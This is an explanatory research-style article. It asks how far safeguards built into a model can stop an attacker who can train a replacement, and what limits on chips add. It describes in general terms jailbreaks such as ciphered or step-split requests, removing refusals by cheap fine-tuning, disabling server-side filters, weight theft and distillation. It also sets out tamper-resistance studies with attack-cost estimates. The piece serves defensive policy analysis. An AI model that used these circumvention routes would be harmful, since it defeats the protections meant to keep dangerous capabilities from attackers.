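# Compute governance when attackers can train their own frontier models

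## What do safeguards on a model protect, and what do limits on compute protect?

Compute governance is the use of rules and technical measures to allocate, restrict or monitor computing power in order to influence who builds which AI systems. "Compute" means both the computing power used to train or run AI models and the chips that supply it. Export controls on AI chips are the best-known example of compute governance. Other examples are requirements that developers report very large training runs, and checks that cloud companies make on their customers.

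Most protections against AI misuse are model-level safeguards, which make a particular model safer. For instance, a developer might train the model to refuse certain requests or secure the file that contains it. These safeguards do not constrain an attacker who can build another model. Compute governance can, but only if the attacker needs a large amount of compute and someone else can deny it or detect its use.

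AI policy researchers already distinguish governing models from governing compute. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "model-level governance" for measures that respond to what a particular model can do, such as access controls on its weights. They place export controls on chips outside that category. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, treat compute and models as separate targets. They put preventing model theft under models, and verifying where a chip is and what it is computing under compute.

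### Training and weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the rules for combining them. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two of the simple processing units that make up a neural network. At the start of training the weights are random, so the output is noise.

Pretraining sets a model's weights to useful values. The developer feeds in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a large model, this process repeats across trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised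 chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but little tendency to answer questions helpfully or to decline them.

Further training, called post-training, turns that base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples, such as well-written answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Post-training has usually taken far less compute than pretraining, although Goemans and colleagues observe that it has become much more resource-intensive since late 2024. Fine-tuning changes the weights by the same basic mechanism as pretraining, so anyone with a copy of the weights, the right software and some chips can do it too.

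A trained model's weights are stored as a file, and a copy works as well as the original. For a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its time, the file can run to terabytes. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

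### Counting compute

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. For language models a common rule of thumb is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token in training. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out the correction takes about four more operations.

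For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small research models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, which by the formula takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At 40 per cent of that rate, 80 H100s would finish the run in about eight days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, is more than 4,000 times larger and would take 30,000 H100s about three months at the same rate. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock of them into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same total capacity.

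Training compute is worth counting because capability has tended to rise with it. Scaling laws, which researchers have measured across many models, describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute grow. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, growing by a factor of about 350 million in 13 years. But training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, because it leaves out the compute used when a model is running, and a model that works longer on a problem can sometimes match a larger one.

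### Safeguards attached to a model

Every model-level safeguard depends on an assumption about the attacker's access. Some are designed for attackers who have an account with the provider and can send requests and read answers. Others are meant to keep working even when the attacker has the weights.

In refusal training, which is part of post-training, the developer gives the model examples of harmful requests and trains it to decline them. Users try to get around this with jailbreaks, such as putting the request into cipher or breaking it into innocuous-looking steps. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they construct such attacks themselves and train the model to resist them. All of this assumes that the attacker has only an account. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing.

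Classifiers and account monitoring run on the provider's servers, outside the model's weights. A classifier checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks those that look dangerous. Monitoring tracks an account over time so that the provider can notice suspicious patterns and end the service. These safeguards are also designed for an attacker who has only an account. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who has the model itself can trivially disable this kind of filter.

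Developers can also filter the training data, removing texts on a dangerous subject before pretraining in the hope that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon, using a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. In one version of their method, a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. A stricter version removed all of them, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. Filtering can protect against an attacker who holds the weights, since there should be little hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to revive. It does not stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody supplies, and the filtered models could still answer questions when given the relevant text.

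Unlearning also aims to make a model ignorant of a particular body of knowledge, but the developer first trains the model on everything and then trains it further to suppress that knowledge. One technique, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text while leaving its processing of ordinary text alone. Suppression may be enough against an account holder, but it must also withstand retraining if an attacker has the weights. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a variant meant to prevent a released model from acquiring a designated capability from new data while keeping the model useful in general.

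Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard holds up against an attacker who has the model's weights. Researchers measure it by how much further training it takes to undo the safeguard, in steps (one step is one update of the weights) or tokens. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text. For safeguards added after pretraining, Casper and colleagues put the best independently confirmed results at several hundred steps.

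Finally, weight security is meant to keep attackers, whether outsiders or staff, from getting the weights at all. The defences are those any organisation would use to protect a valuable secret, such as restricted access, isolated systems and vetting. According to the research organisation RAND (2024), weights need this protection more than other parts of a model because they embody everything the developer spent on chips, data and research. An attacker could still reproduce the model without the weights, but would have to assemble all those inputs again. Once attackers have the weights, they need only the model's basic design, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough compute to run it. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, puts the number of distinct attack routes at 38.

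### Why compute can be governed

Data, algorithms and compute are the technical inputs to an AI model, and skilled people combine them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it has four properties that the others lack or have to a lesser degree.

The compute used for large training runs is detectable because it requires thousands of chips in one place, with the power and cooling to match. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, of the kind Amazon had announced, would draw over 25 megawatts before cooling. A building like that is hard to hide, though an owner could put it underground or inside another industrial site. Finding the building also would not reveal what is running in it.

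Compute is excludable because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it. While one user occupies a chip's capacity, nobody else can use that capacity. A published algorithm or dataset can be copied and shared at almost no cost, and the copies remain after the original is withdrawn.

Officials can measure compute in a way they can't measure the talent of a research team. They can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth. They can use these figures to estimate whether a given cluster could complete a training run of a given size.

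The AI chip industry is also concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML produced. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip. A rule that binds a handful of companies can therefore affect nearly everyone who wants these chips.

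Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the trained model that results, on all four counts:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

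The ratings are judgements, but the contrast between the outer columns is important. Training a frontier model takes an industrial-scale facility, while running one copy takes comparatively little hardware, which is hard to detect. Sastry and colleagues give this as one reason to regulate the development of such models as well as their use.

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for control over compute. Visibility means knowing who is developing powerful AI. A government can require cloud companies to report very large jobs, or keep a register of chips. Allocation means changing who has compute and for what purpose, for example by subsidising university researchers or refusing sales to a rival state. Enforcement means using compute to make people follow rules. A regulator might have chips built so that they cannot be networked beyond a certain number, or arrange for a risky training run to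 need several parties' consent. Some measures of these kinds were already in force when Sastry and colleagues wrote, and others were only sketches that would need basic research first.

### Four levels of attacker

Attackers differ in which model they can work on, and this depends largely on their resources. Four levels are enough to sort the defences.

The account holder (level one) uses somebody else's model on somebody else's servers. They attack by prompting the model, or by fine-tuning it through the provider's interface if the provider offers that. The provider sees the traffic and can cut it off.

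The fine-tuner (level two) downloads an open-weight model and alters it on private or rented chips. No provider stands between the attacker and the model, and the developer cannot recall the file. The quality of the available open-weight models limits what this attacker can do. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

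At level three, the attacker targets a closed model, either by stealing its weights or by distilling it. RAND sorts potential thieves into five classes of its own, according to their ability to mount cyber operations, and the most capable are states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, although RAND counts at least one earlier leak of a model that was among the most capable of its day. Distillation does not require a break-in. The attacker collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. However, the attacker needs access to a model that somebody else has built until they have collected enough answers.

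The attacker at level four trains a model from random weights, without using anyone else's model. This takes data, much of which is public, and know-how, which is hard to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that the methods behind advanced AI are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can be enough to pass some of them on. Above all, training takes compute, enough to bring the cost of a leading model to hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting model has no refusals, filters or monitoring unless the attacker adds them.

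An attacker able to train a model may well prefer to steal or download one, so the levels describe what each attacker could do and do not predict what any of them will do. Up to level three, a developer other than the attacker built the model and had the chance to protect it, but at level four the attacker is the developer. The question is then what defence remains, and whether control over chips can provide it.

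## Why does no safeguard built into a model stop an attacker who can train another?

An attacker who can afford to train a model will break another developer's safeguard only if that costs less than training their own model. So no safeguard, however well designed, can force the attacker to spend more than the cost of training a model.

### The cost ceiling

Suppose an attacker has the weights of a safeguarded model and wants a certain level of performance on a harmful task. The attacker could undo the safeguard by training the model further. Alternatively, they could distil an equivalent model from its answers, or train an equivalent from scratch. A sensible attacker takes the cheapest route, so:

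attack cost = min(cost of undoing the safeguard, cost of distilling an equivalent, cost of training an equivalent from scratch)

Only the first of these costs depends on how well the safeguard resists tampering. As the developer improves the safeguard, the cost of the attack rises until it reaches the lower of the other two. Improving the safeguard beyond that point makes no difference to this attacker, because they have already switched to another route.

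The attack-cost ratio puts this on a scale that works for models of any size:

attack-cost ratio = attack cost ÷ cost of training an equivalent from scratch

The ratio of the cost of the attacker's cheapest option to the cost of training from scratch cannot exceed 1, because training from scratch is itself an option. If training costs 100 units, distilling costs 80 and undoing the safeguard costs 1, the ratio is 0.01. Making the safeguard 50 times as expensive to undo raises the ratio to 0.5. Another 50-fold increase would bring that cost to 2,500, but the attacker would distil for 80 instead, so the ratio would rise only to 0.8.

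*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) mentions an extreme case in which a developer could get very strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. The file would not help an attacker, who would need to train a model from scratch, so the ratio would be 1. The model would also be useless to everyone else, which is why researchers measure how a safeguard affects a model's ordinary abilities as well as how hard it is to remove.

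The ceiling on a safeguard's protection depends on what counts as an equivalent model. An attacker who needs one narrow skill may manage with a smaller model than the one under attack, which lowers the ceiling. The costs should include data, staff and failed attempts as well as compute, but most experiments report only the amount of further training, so only ratios of compute can be worked out from them.

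### What designers of safeguards assume about attackers

Researchers who build tamper-resistant safeguards generally accept this limit and state it when they describe the attacker. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues developed one of the first methods meant to preserve a language model's safeguards under fine-tuning. During training, they simulated an attacker's fine-tuning, then adjusted the weights so that the model would remain safe afterwards. They assumed an attacker with enough compute for perhaps 500 fine-tuning steps. They excluded attackers who would use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, because those attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

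In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) make the same exclusion a formal condition. They study model locking, which means changing a model so that it runs normally but takes a lot of compute to fine-tune for any purpose. They assume that the attacker has the published weights and knows exactly how the lock works, but has far less compute than either pretraining or distilling a comparable model would take. They consider those two amounts to be of the same order, and say that no defence can withstand an attacker with that much compute.

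Their definition of the attacker's cost is also a minimum over routes. For a locked model *g*, a task *T* and a target performance *p*, it is:

*C*<sub>T</sub>(*g* → *p*) = the lowest cost of any strategy that brings *g* to performance *p* on *T*

Only strategies that a real attacker could carry out count, and a strategy's cost includes any trial runs needed to find settings that work. A lock succeeds if this cost is at least κ times the cost of adapting the original, unlocked model, where κ is greater than 1. This standard is much easier to meet than an attack-cost ratio near 1 because fine-tuning an unlocked model costs so little.

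The convention extends beyond text. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, train image generators to resist editing pictures that their owners have protected, and they treat training a replacement model as out of scope. *Token Buncher* (2025) describes limiting the attacker's steps as a widely adopted standard. In the work it reviews, attackers typically get at most 250 steps when they fine-tune all the weights, or 2,000 to 2,500 with a lighter method that updates only one or two per cent of them. It explains that attackers would choose fine-tuning because building a harmful model from scratch costs far more.

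A study comparing safeguards can reasonably exclude well-funded attackers. But if it does, a finding that a model resists 500 steps of fine-tuning doesn't apply to an attacker with a training cluster.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, describes a family of methods intended to make removing a safeguard more comparable to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. If they worked, the attack-cost ratio would be close to its ceiling of 1.

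### How far present defences are from the ceiling

Safeguards that developers add after pretraining are far from able to stop an attacker who can train another model. Tamirisa and colleagues tested their method against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Two other teams later found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities, which is partly why O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their own comparison.

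According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report that they resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but other teams have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the lower figure. Casper and colleagues add that even an attack of thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In their view, enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so designers can at best make the process onerous.

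Filtering the pretraining data does better. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues held out for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the details of that attack allow a rough estimate of the ratio. The team fine-tuned the models on 24,453 documents about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, going through the whole set twice. Pretraining had used 550 billion tokens. For a given model, compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so:

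305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.00055, or about 0.06 per cent

Measured in chip time, the figure is somewhat higher, at about 0.2 per cent of pretraining. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s, or 34 chip-hours. Pretraining would have taken roughly 15,000 chip-hours at the 40 per cent rate assumed earlier for the H100, a chip of similar speed.

These figures are minimums for that attack only, because the filtered models had not recovered the missing knowledge when it ended. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with supplying the relevant documents, every defence they tried failed.

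O'Brien and colleagues do not think 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is a lot. They reason that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the chips, code and skill to run thousands more. They think good data may be the real obstacle. The test questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble. If so, the compute ratio understates the cost of an attack, although nobody yet knows how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

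Filtering only withholds material. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested whether a developer could also actively suppress a subject during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of four sizes, the largest with about 1 billion weights. They used a classifier to rank the documents in an educational web dataset by medical content, removed the most medical ones until they had taken out 20 per cent of the tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the reverse direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

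To test the result, they fine-tuned each model on medical research papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict unseen papers as well as a model of the same size trained on all the data. The table compares filtering alone with filtering plus suppression. Its last column divides the tokens needed after suppression by the tokens used in pretraining, about 20 per weight.

| Weights | Pretraining tokens | Tokens to recover, filtering alone | Tokens to recover, with suppression | Increase | Share of pretraining |
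|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 times | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 times | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 times | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 times | 0.010% |

For the largest model, recovery after suppression took more than 20 times as much compute as recovery after filtering alone. For unlearning after pretraining, which Glarou and Jaggi tried for comparison, the figure was only about one and a half times. Suppression made the model somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject, and hardly worse at general text.

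Even with a 20-fold increase, though, the attack is still very small compared with training. Its 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01 per cent of the 20.6 billion used in training, and Glarou and Jaggi themselves call such budgets small. At six operations per weight per token, the attack would take a single H100 about half a minute at 40 per cent utilisation. After filtering alone, it would take about two seconds.

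The last column does not rise with model size. Larger models take more pretraining, and the training needed to undo the suppression has at best grown in proportion. Glarou and Jaggi emphasise that the advantage of suppression over filtering grows with model size, which is true and encouraging, but this partly reflects how poorly filtering alone holds up in the larger models.

The figure of 0.01 per cent may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger than the ones tested, or for hazardous knowledge, which may behave differently from medicine. The attack was also measured by how well the model predicted medical papers, which is not the same as answering medical questions. On question-answering tests, the suppressed model still trailed the filtered one after a longer attack, equal to 0.08 per cent of pretraining. But the researchers did not try every kind of attack, and a better one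 might need less compute. The estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 100 for the ratio to reach even 1 per cent.

Model locking is another way to make fine-tuning take more compute. Sakamoto and colleagues replaced parts of a small open-weight model with much deeper networks that compute nearly the same thing. Running a model requires only one pass through it, and the computer can discard intermediate results. Training has to keep those results or compute them again, so extra depth increases the resources needed for training more than those needed for running the model. Fine-tuning the locked model to its best result took at least 6.4 times as much compute as fine-tuning the unlocked model to the same result, and the locked model never reached the unlocked model's best.

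The lock also has drawbacks for legitimate users. It lowered the model's score on a standard test of general knowledge from 40.3 to 36.8 per cent, and anyone fine-tuning the model for a harmless purpose needs the same extra compute as an attacker. Even with the lock, fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. If fine-tuning the unlocked model takes 0.01 per cent of pretraining compute, a 6.4-fold increase raises that to only 0.064 per cent.

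One defence comes close to the ceiling, but it requires that no participant hold the whole model, so it cannot protect a published one. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) considers a large model that many strangers train and run together, each holding only one piece. Every so often, neighbouring participants alter their pieces in random ways that cancel out. The whole model works as before, but pieces collected at different times no longer fit together. In experiments on models of up to about 1 billion weights, an attacker who had collected mismatched pieces needed at least 60 per cent of the tokens required to train from scratch.

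Long and colleagues have a commercial reason to measure this, since participants can charge for a model only if nobody can steal it. Their "excludability ratio" is the compute needed to produce an equivalent model divided by the compute needed to train the original, so it is similar to the attack-cost ratio. Its high value depends on the attacker never having a complete set of weights, so it is little evidence of what a safeguard can do once the weights are out. Even without the weights, an attacker with enough compute can train another model.

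### Why removing knowledge gives no guarantee

A filtered model never learned the dangerous material. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this absence of information is not enough to prove that an attack on the model must take a long time.

They measure information as mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces your uncertainty about another. It is zero if a model's output gives no clue to the right answer. Their simplest counterexample is a model with a single weight, *a*. The input is either +1 or −1, the model multiplies it by *a*, and the right answer is the input itself. When *a* = 0, the output is always 0, so the mutual information is zero. The error is ½(*a* − 1)², which has a slope of −1 there. One training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, and the model then gets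 every answer right.

This toy model contains no information about the answers but is ideally set up to learn them. Mutual information measures what a model reveals at release, whereas how quickly it recovers the answers depends on how its outputs change when its weights change. Two models can therefore give identical answers and contain the same information, yet learn at very different speeds.

Rosati and colleagues then re-tested two Deep Ignorance models, one with strong filtering and one with none, using short attacks of 293 updates. As released, the filtered model reached 58.5 per cent accuracy on the questions used in the attack, against 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model. After an adjustment that took little compute and did not change its answers, the filtered model reached 69.3 per cent. On questions held back from the attack, the gap between the models shrank from about 15 percentage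 points to 6. They also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one without removing any of its training data.

Rosati and colleagues suggest at one point that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance. That goes further than their evidence. They ran each attack three times on one pair of models, and part of the gap remained on the held-back questions. Elsewhere they limit the finding to these runs and this budget, and say that filtering can still be useful. The result does at least mean that the figure of 0.06 per cent is not a reliable lower limit for other attacks. A guarantee would have to limit how much progress any permitted attack could make at every stage, and Rosati and colleagues do not claim to have one. Even such a guarantee would cover only the effort needed to undo the safeguard, and the attacker could still train another model.

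### What follows for control over chips

Better safeguards push attackers towards projects that need a lot of compute. The table shows what different attack-cost ratios would mean for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The first ratio comes from the DETER experiment, but there is no evidence that it would hold for a model this large.

| Attack-cost ratio | Compute for the attack | Approximate hardware |
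|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10²² FLOP | 80 H100s for under four days |
| 1% | 10²⁴ FLOP | 300 H100s for three months |
| 10% | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,000 H100s for three months |
| 100% | 10²⁶ FLOP | 30,000 H100s for three months |

A job in the first row would be hard to tell apart from ordinary commercial or academic work. The case for compute governance depends on the attacker needing thousands of chips, which is true only in the last two rows. Compute governance is therefore most useful against the largest jobs, and developers can make it useful against more attacks by building safeguards that are harder to remove.

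Controls on chips also affect the ceiling itself. Someone who cannot obtain enough chips cannot train from scratch at any price, so the attack cost becomes that of the cheaper remaining route. But raising the cost of training through export controls has no effect on an attacker who already has a cheaper option, such as downloading a model with the desired capability and fine-tuning away its refusals for tens of dollars.

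At present, compute governance can protect mainly capabilities that the best open-weight models lack and that an attacker cannot get by theft or distillation. There may be few such capabilities, because open-weight models follow the frontier closely. There would be more if open-weight models with dangerous capabilities had durable safeguards, because an attacker could not just download what they wanted.

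### Does the ceiling make safeguards pointless?

Safeguards can still be worth building even though they cannot stop an attacker who is able to train an equivalent model, because very few people can train a frontier model. For everyone else, the compute needed to undo a safeguard matters, and it could be raised a great deal. If undoing a safeguard took 10 per cent of the compute needed to train the model, an attacker would need thousands of chips for months, which would rule out practically all individuals and most organisations.

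A better objection is that attackers can share a model once its safeguards are removed. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four groups by resources: ordinary users who don't modify the weights, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a model's own developers. Once a professional team has stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model and published the result, an ordinary user can download and run it. Only one party has to do the work, and everyone else can use the result with little effort or expense.

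Sakamoto and colleagues recognise the same problem in model locking. They estimate that completely undoing their lock would take about as many resources as applying it. An attacker with a single use in mind would do better to fine-tune the locked model directly, but removing the lock could be worthwhile for an attacker with several tasks or a group that shares the unlocked copy.

For an open-weight model, the attacker who matters is the most capable one who is willing to share. A safeguard that defeats 99 per cent of attackers may protect nobody if one of the rest publishes a version of the model without it. The safeguard could still delay attackers, since somebody has to remove it first. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this delay may be short. Their method increased the number of passes through the attacker's data needed to remove an image protection from one to more than 20, which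 they describe as a delay on a single consumer graphics card rather than security.

Safeguards on closed models avoid much of this difficulty. As long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, each attacker has to get past the refusals, classifiers and monitoring separately, and nobody can pass around a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. The developer can also fix a weakness once it is found. These safeguards can keep a capability from a great many people, but they do nothing to stop a state or company that trains its own model.

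Such an actor could also publish its model, and the sharing problem would then return at the highest level of capability. But a state that has built a dangerous system for its own advantage has good reason to keep it secret, and a company usually wants to sell access to a model it spent so much to build. Whether sharing undermines safeguards at the frontier therefore depends on the motives of the few actors who can train frontier models, as well as on how many there are.

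## Who could pay for a frontier training run, and would they choose to?

Many governments and large companies could pay for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a smaller number could pay for one of 10²⁶. Few of them would do it just to cause harm, because an attacker can usually get a model that is nearly as good for far less money.

### The price of the final run

The final training run is the one that produces the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, work out its cost from the number of operations and the rental price of chips. Their formula, written for the research institute Epoch AI, is:

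cost = total FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves in practice. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the part in brackets is the number of useful operations one chip performs in an hour. For an H100 at 40 per cent utilisation, this is:

9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

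A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes about 7 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁶ takes about 70 million. At $2 per chip-hour, those runs would cost $14 million and $140 million.

Renting H100s now costs more than that. According to *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the price on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. On 28 November 2026 the rental price was $2.95, as EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports. At that price, the two runs would cost about $21 million and $207 million. Measures of the price vary, though. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the transaction price at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53, so the larger run could have cost anywhere from $192 million to $248 million.

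Utilisation affects the cost more than the choice of price index does. Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining on the H800, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. They assume even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that time producing answers. An inexperienced team, or one with second-best hardware, could easily pay double.

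| Training compute | Cost at 40% utilisation | Cost at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $21 million | $41 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $207 million | $414 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $1.0 billion | $2.1 billion |

The last row is the size of the largest known training run, which Epoch AI identifies as xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. There may have been larger runs since then, because leading developers rarely publish the size of their runs. Renting chips is an expensive way to train a model at this scale. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as those based on chip wear and electricity. Poleg uses estimates based on wear and electricity in *The price of the frontier*, and puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars,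 roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

Good models can take much less compute than Grok 4 did. Grok 4 scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of many benchmark scores. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 about six months later with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than one eightieth of Grok 4's compute. By the formula, that run would cost about $12 million at today's prices. Several other leading open-weight models of late 2025 took between 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

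### Experiments, staff and chips

Developing Kimi K2.5 would cost more than the $12 million for its final run. Before that run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates training data, and may train models that it never releases, and some runs fail. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs of the models it released.

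Two much smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong, and Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of the models they had published. Final runs made up about 23 per cent of MiniMax's annual spending of $141 million and 12 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. If a newcomer divided its spending in the same proportions as these three companies, a final run of $21 million would imply $90 million to $215 million of research compute. This probably overstates the cost of a single model, since the companies were developing several at once.

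Staff are an additional expense. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4. If staff made up the same share here, the 10²⁵ FLOP project would cost between $130 million and $420 million in total, and a 10²⁶ FLOP project would cost ten times as much. Pay varies a lot by country. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Any data the developer has to buy would add to the total.

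A follower may be able to avoid some of this. Companies at the frontier have to find out which ideas work. Others can then learn from their publications, hire their researchers, study how their models behave or train on their models' answers. Just knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to put its effort. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that training one of them, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

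The spending data only weakly support the idea that followers can skip the experiments. If they could, final runs should take up a larger share of their compute budgets than of OpenAI's. This is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Even MiniMax spent over three quarters of its research compute on work other than final runs. Copying seems to make experiments cheaper, but followers still need to run some of their own.

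A large run does not guarantee a good model either. xAI used more pretraining data for Grok 4 than any other developer had used, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, yet evaluators did not find the model markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors had made. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says small experiments are essential before a developer commits to a long and costly run. An attacker with money but no experienced team would probably get much less from 10²⁵ FLOP than Moonshot did from about half that.

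The formula also assumes that the chips are available to rent. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers it asked had none left. Contracts for tens of thousands of chips typically run for four or five years, and AI companies sign most of them. Three months on 30,000 H100s would cost roughly $130 million at $2 an hour, but a four-year contract for the same chips would commit the customer to paying $2.1 billion. A customer could sublet the remaining time, as some have done, but would first have to persuade a provider to sign the contract.

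### Who could afford it?

The United States and China could clearly pay for a frontier training run. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A rented run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about 2 per cent of that.

Chinese companies have much less compute, but they have enough for a run of that size. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's Ascend chips, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI had earlier put the largest known site at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. If Colossus 2 is at least that big, Horinger has at least 49,000, enough to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months at 40 per cent utilisation.

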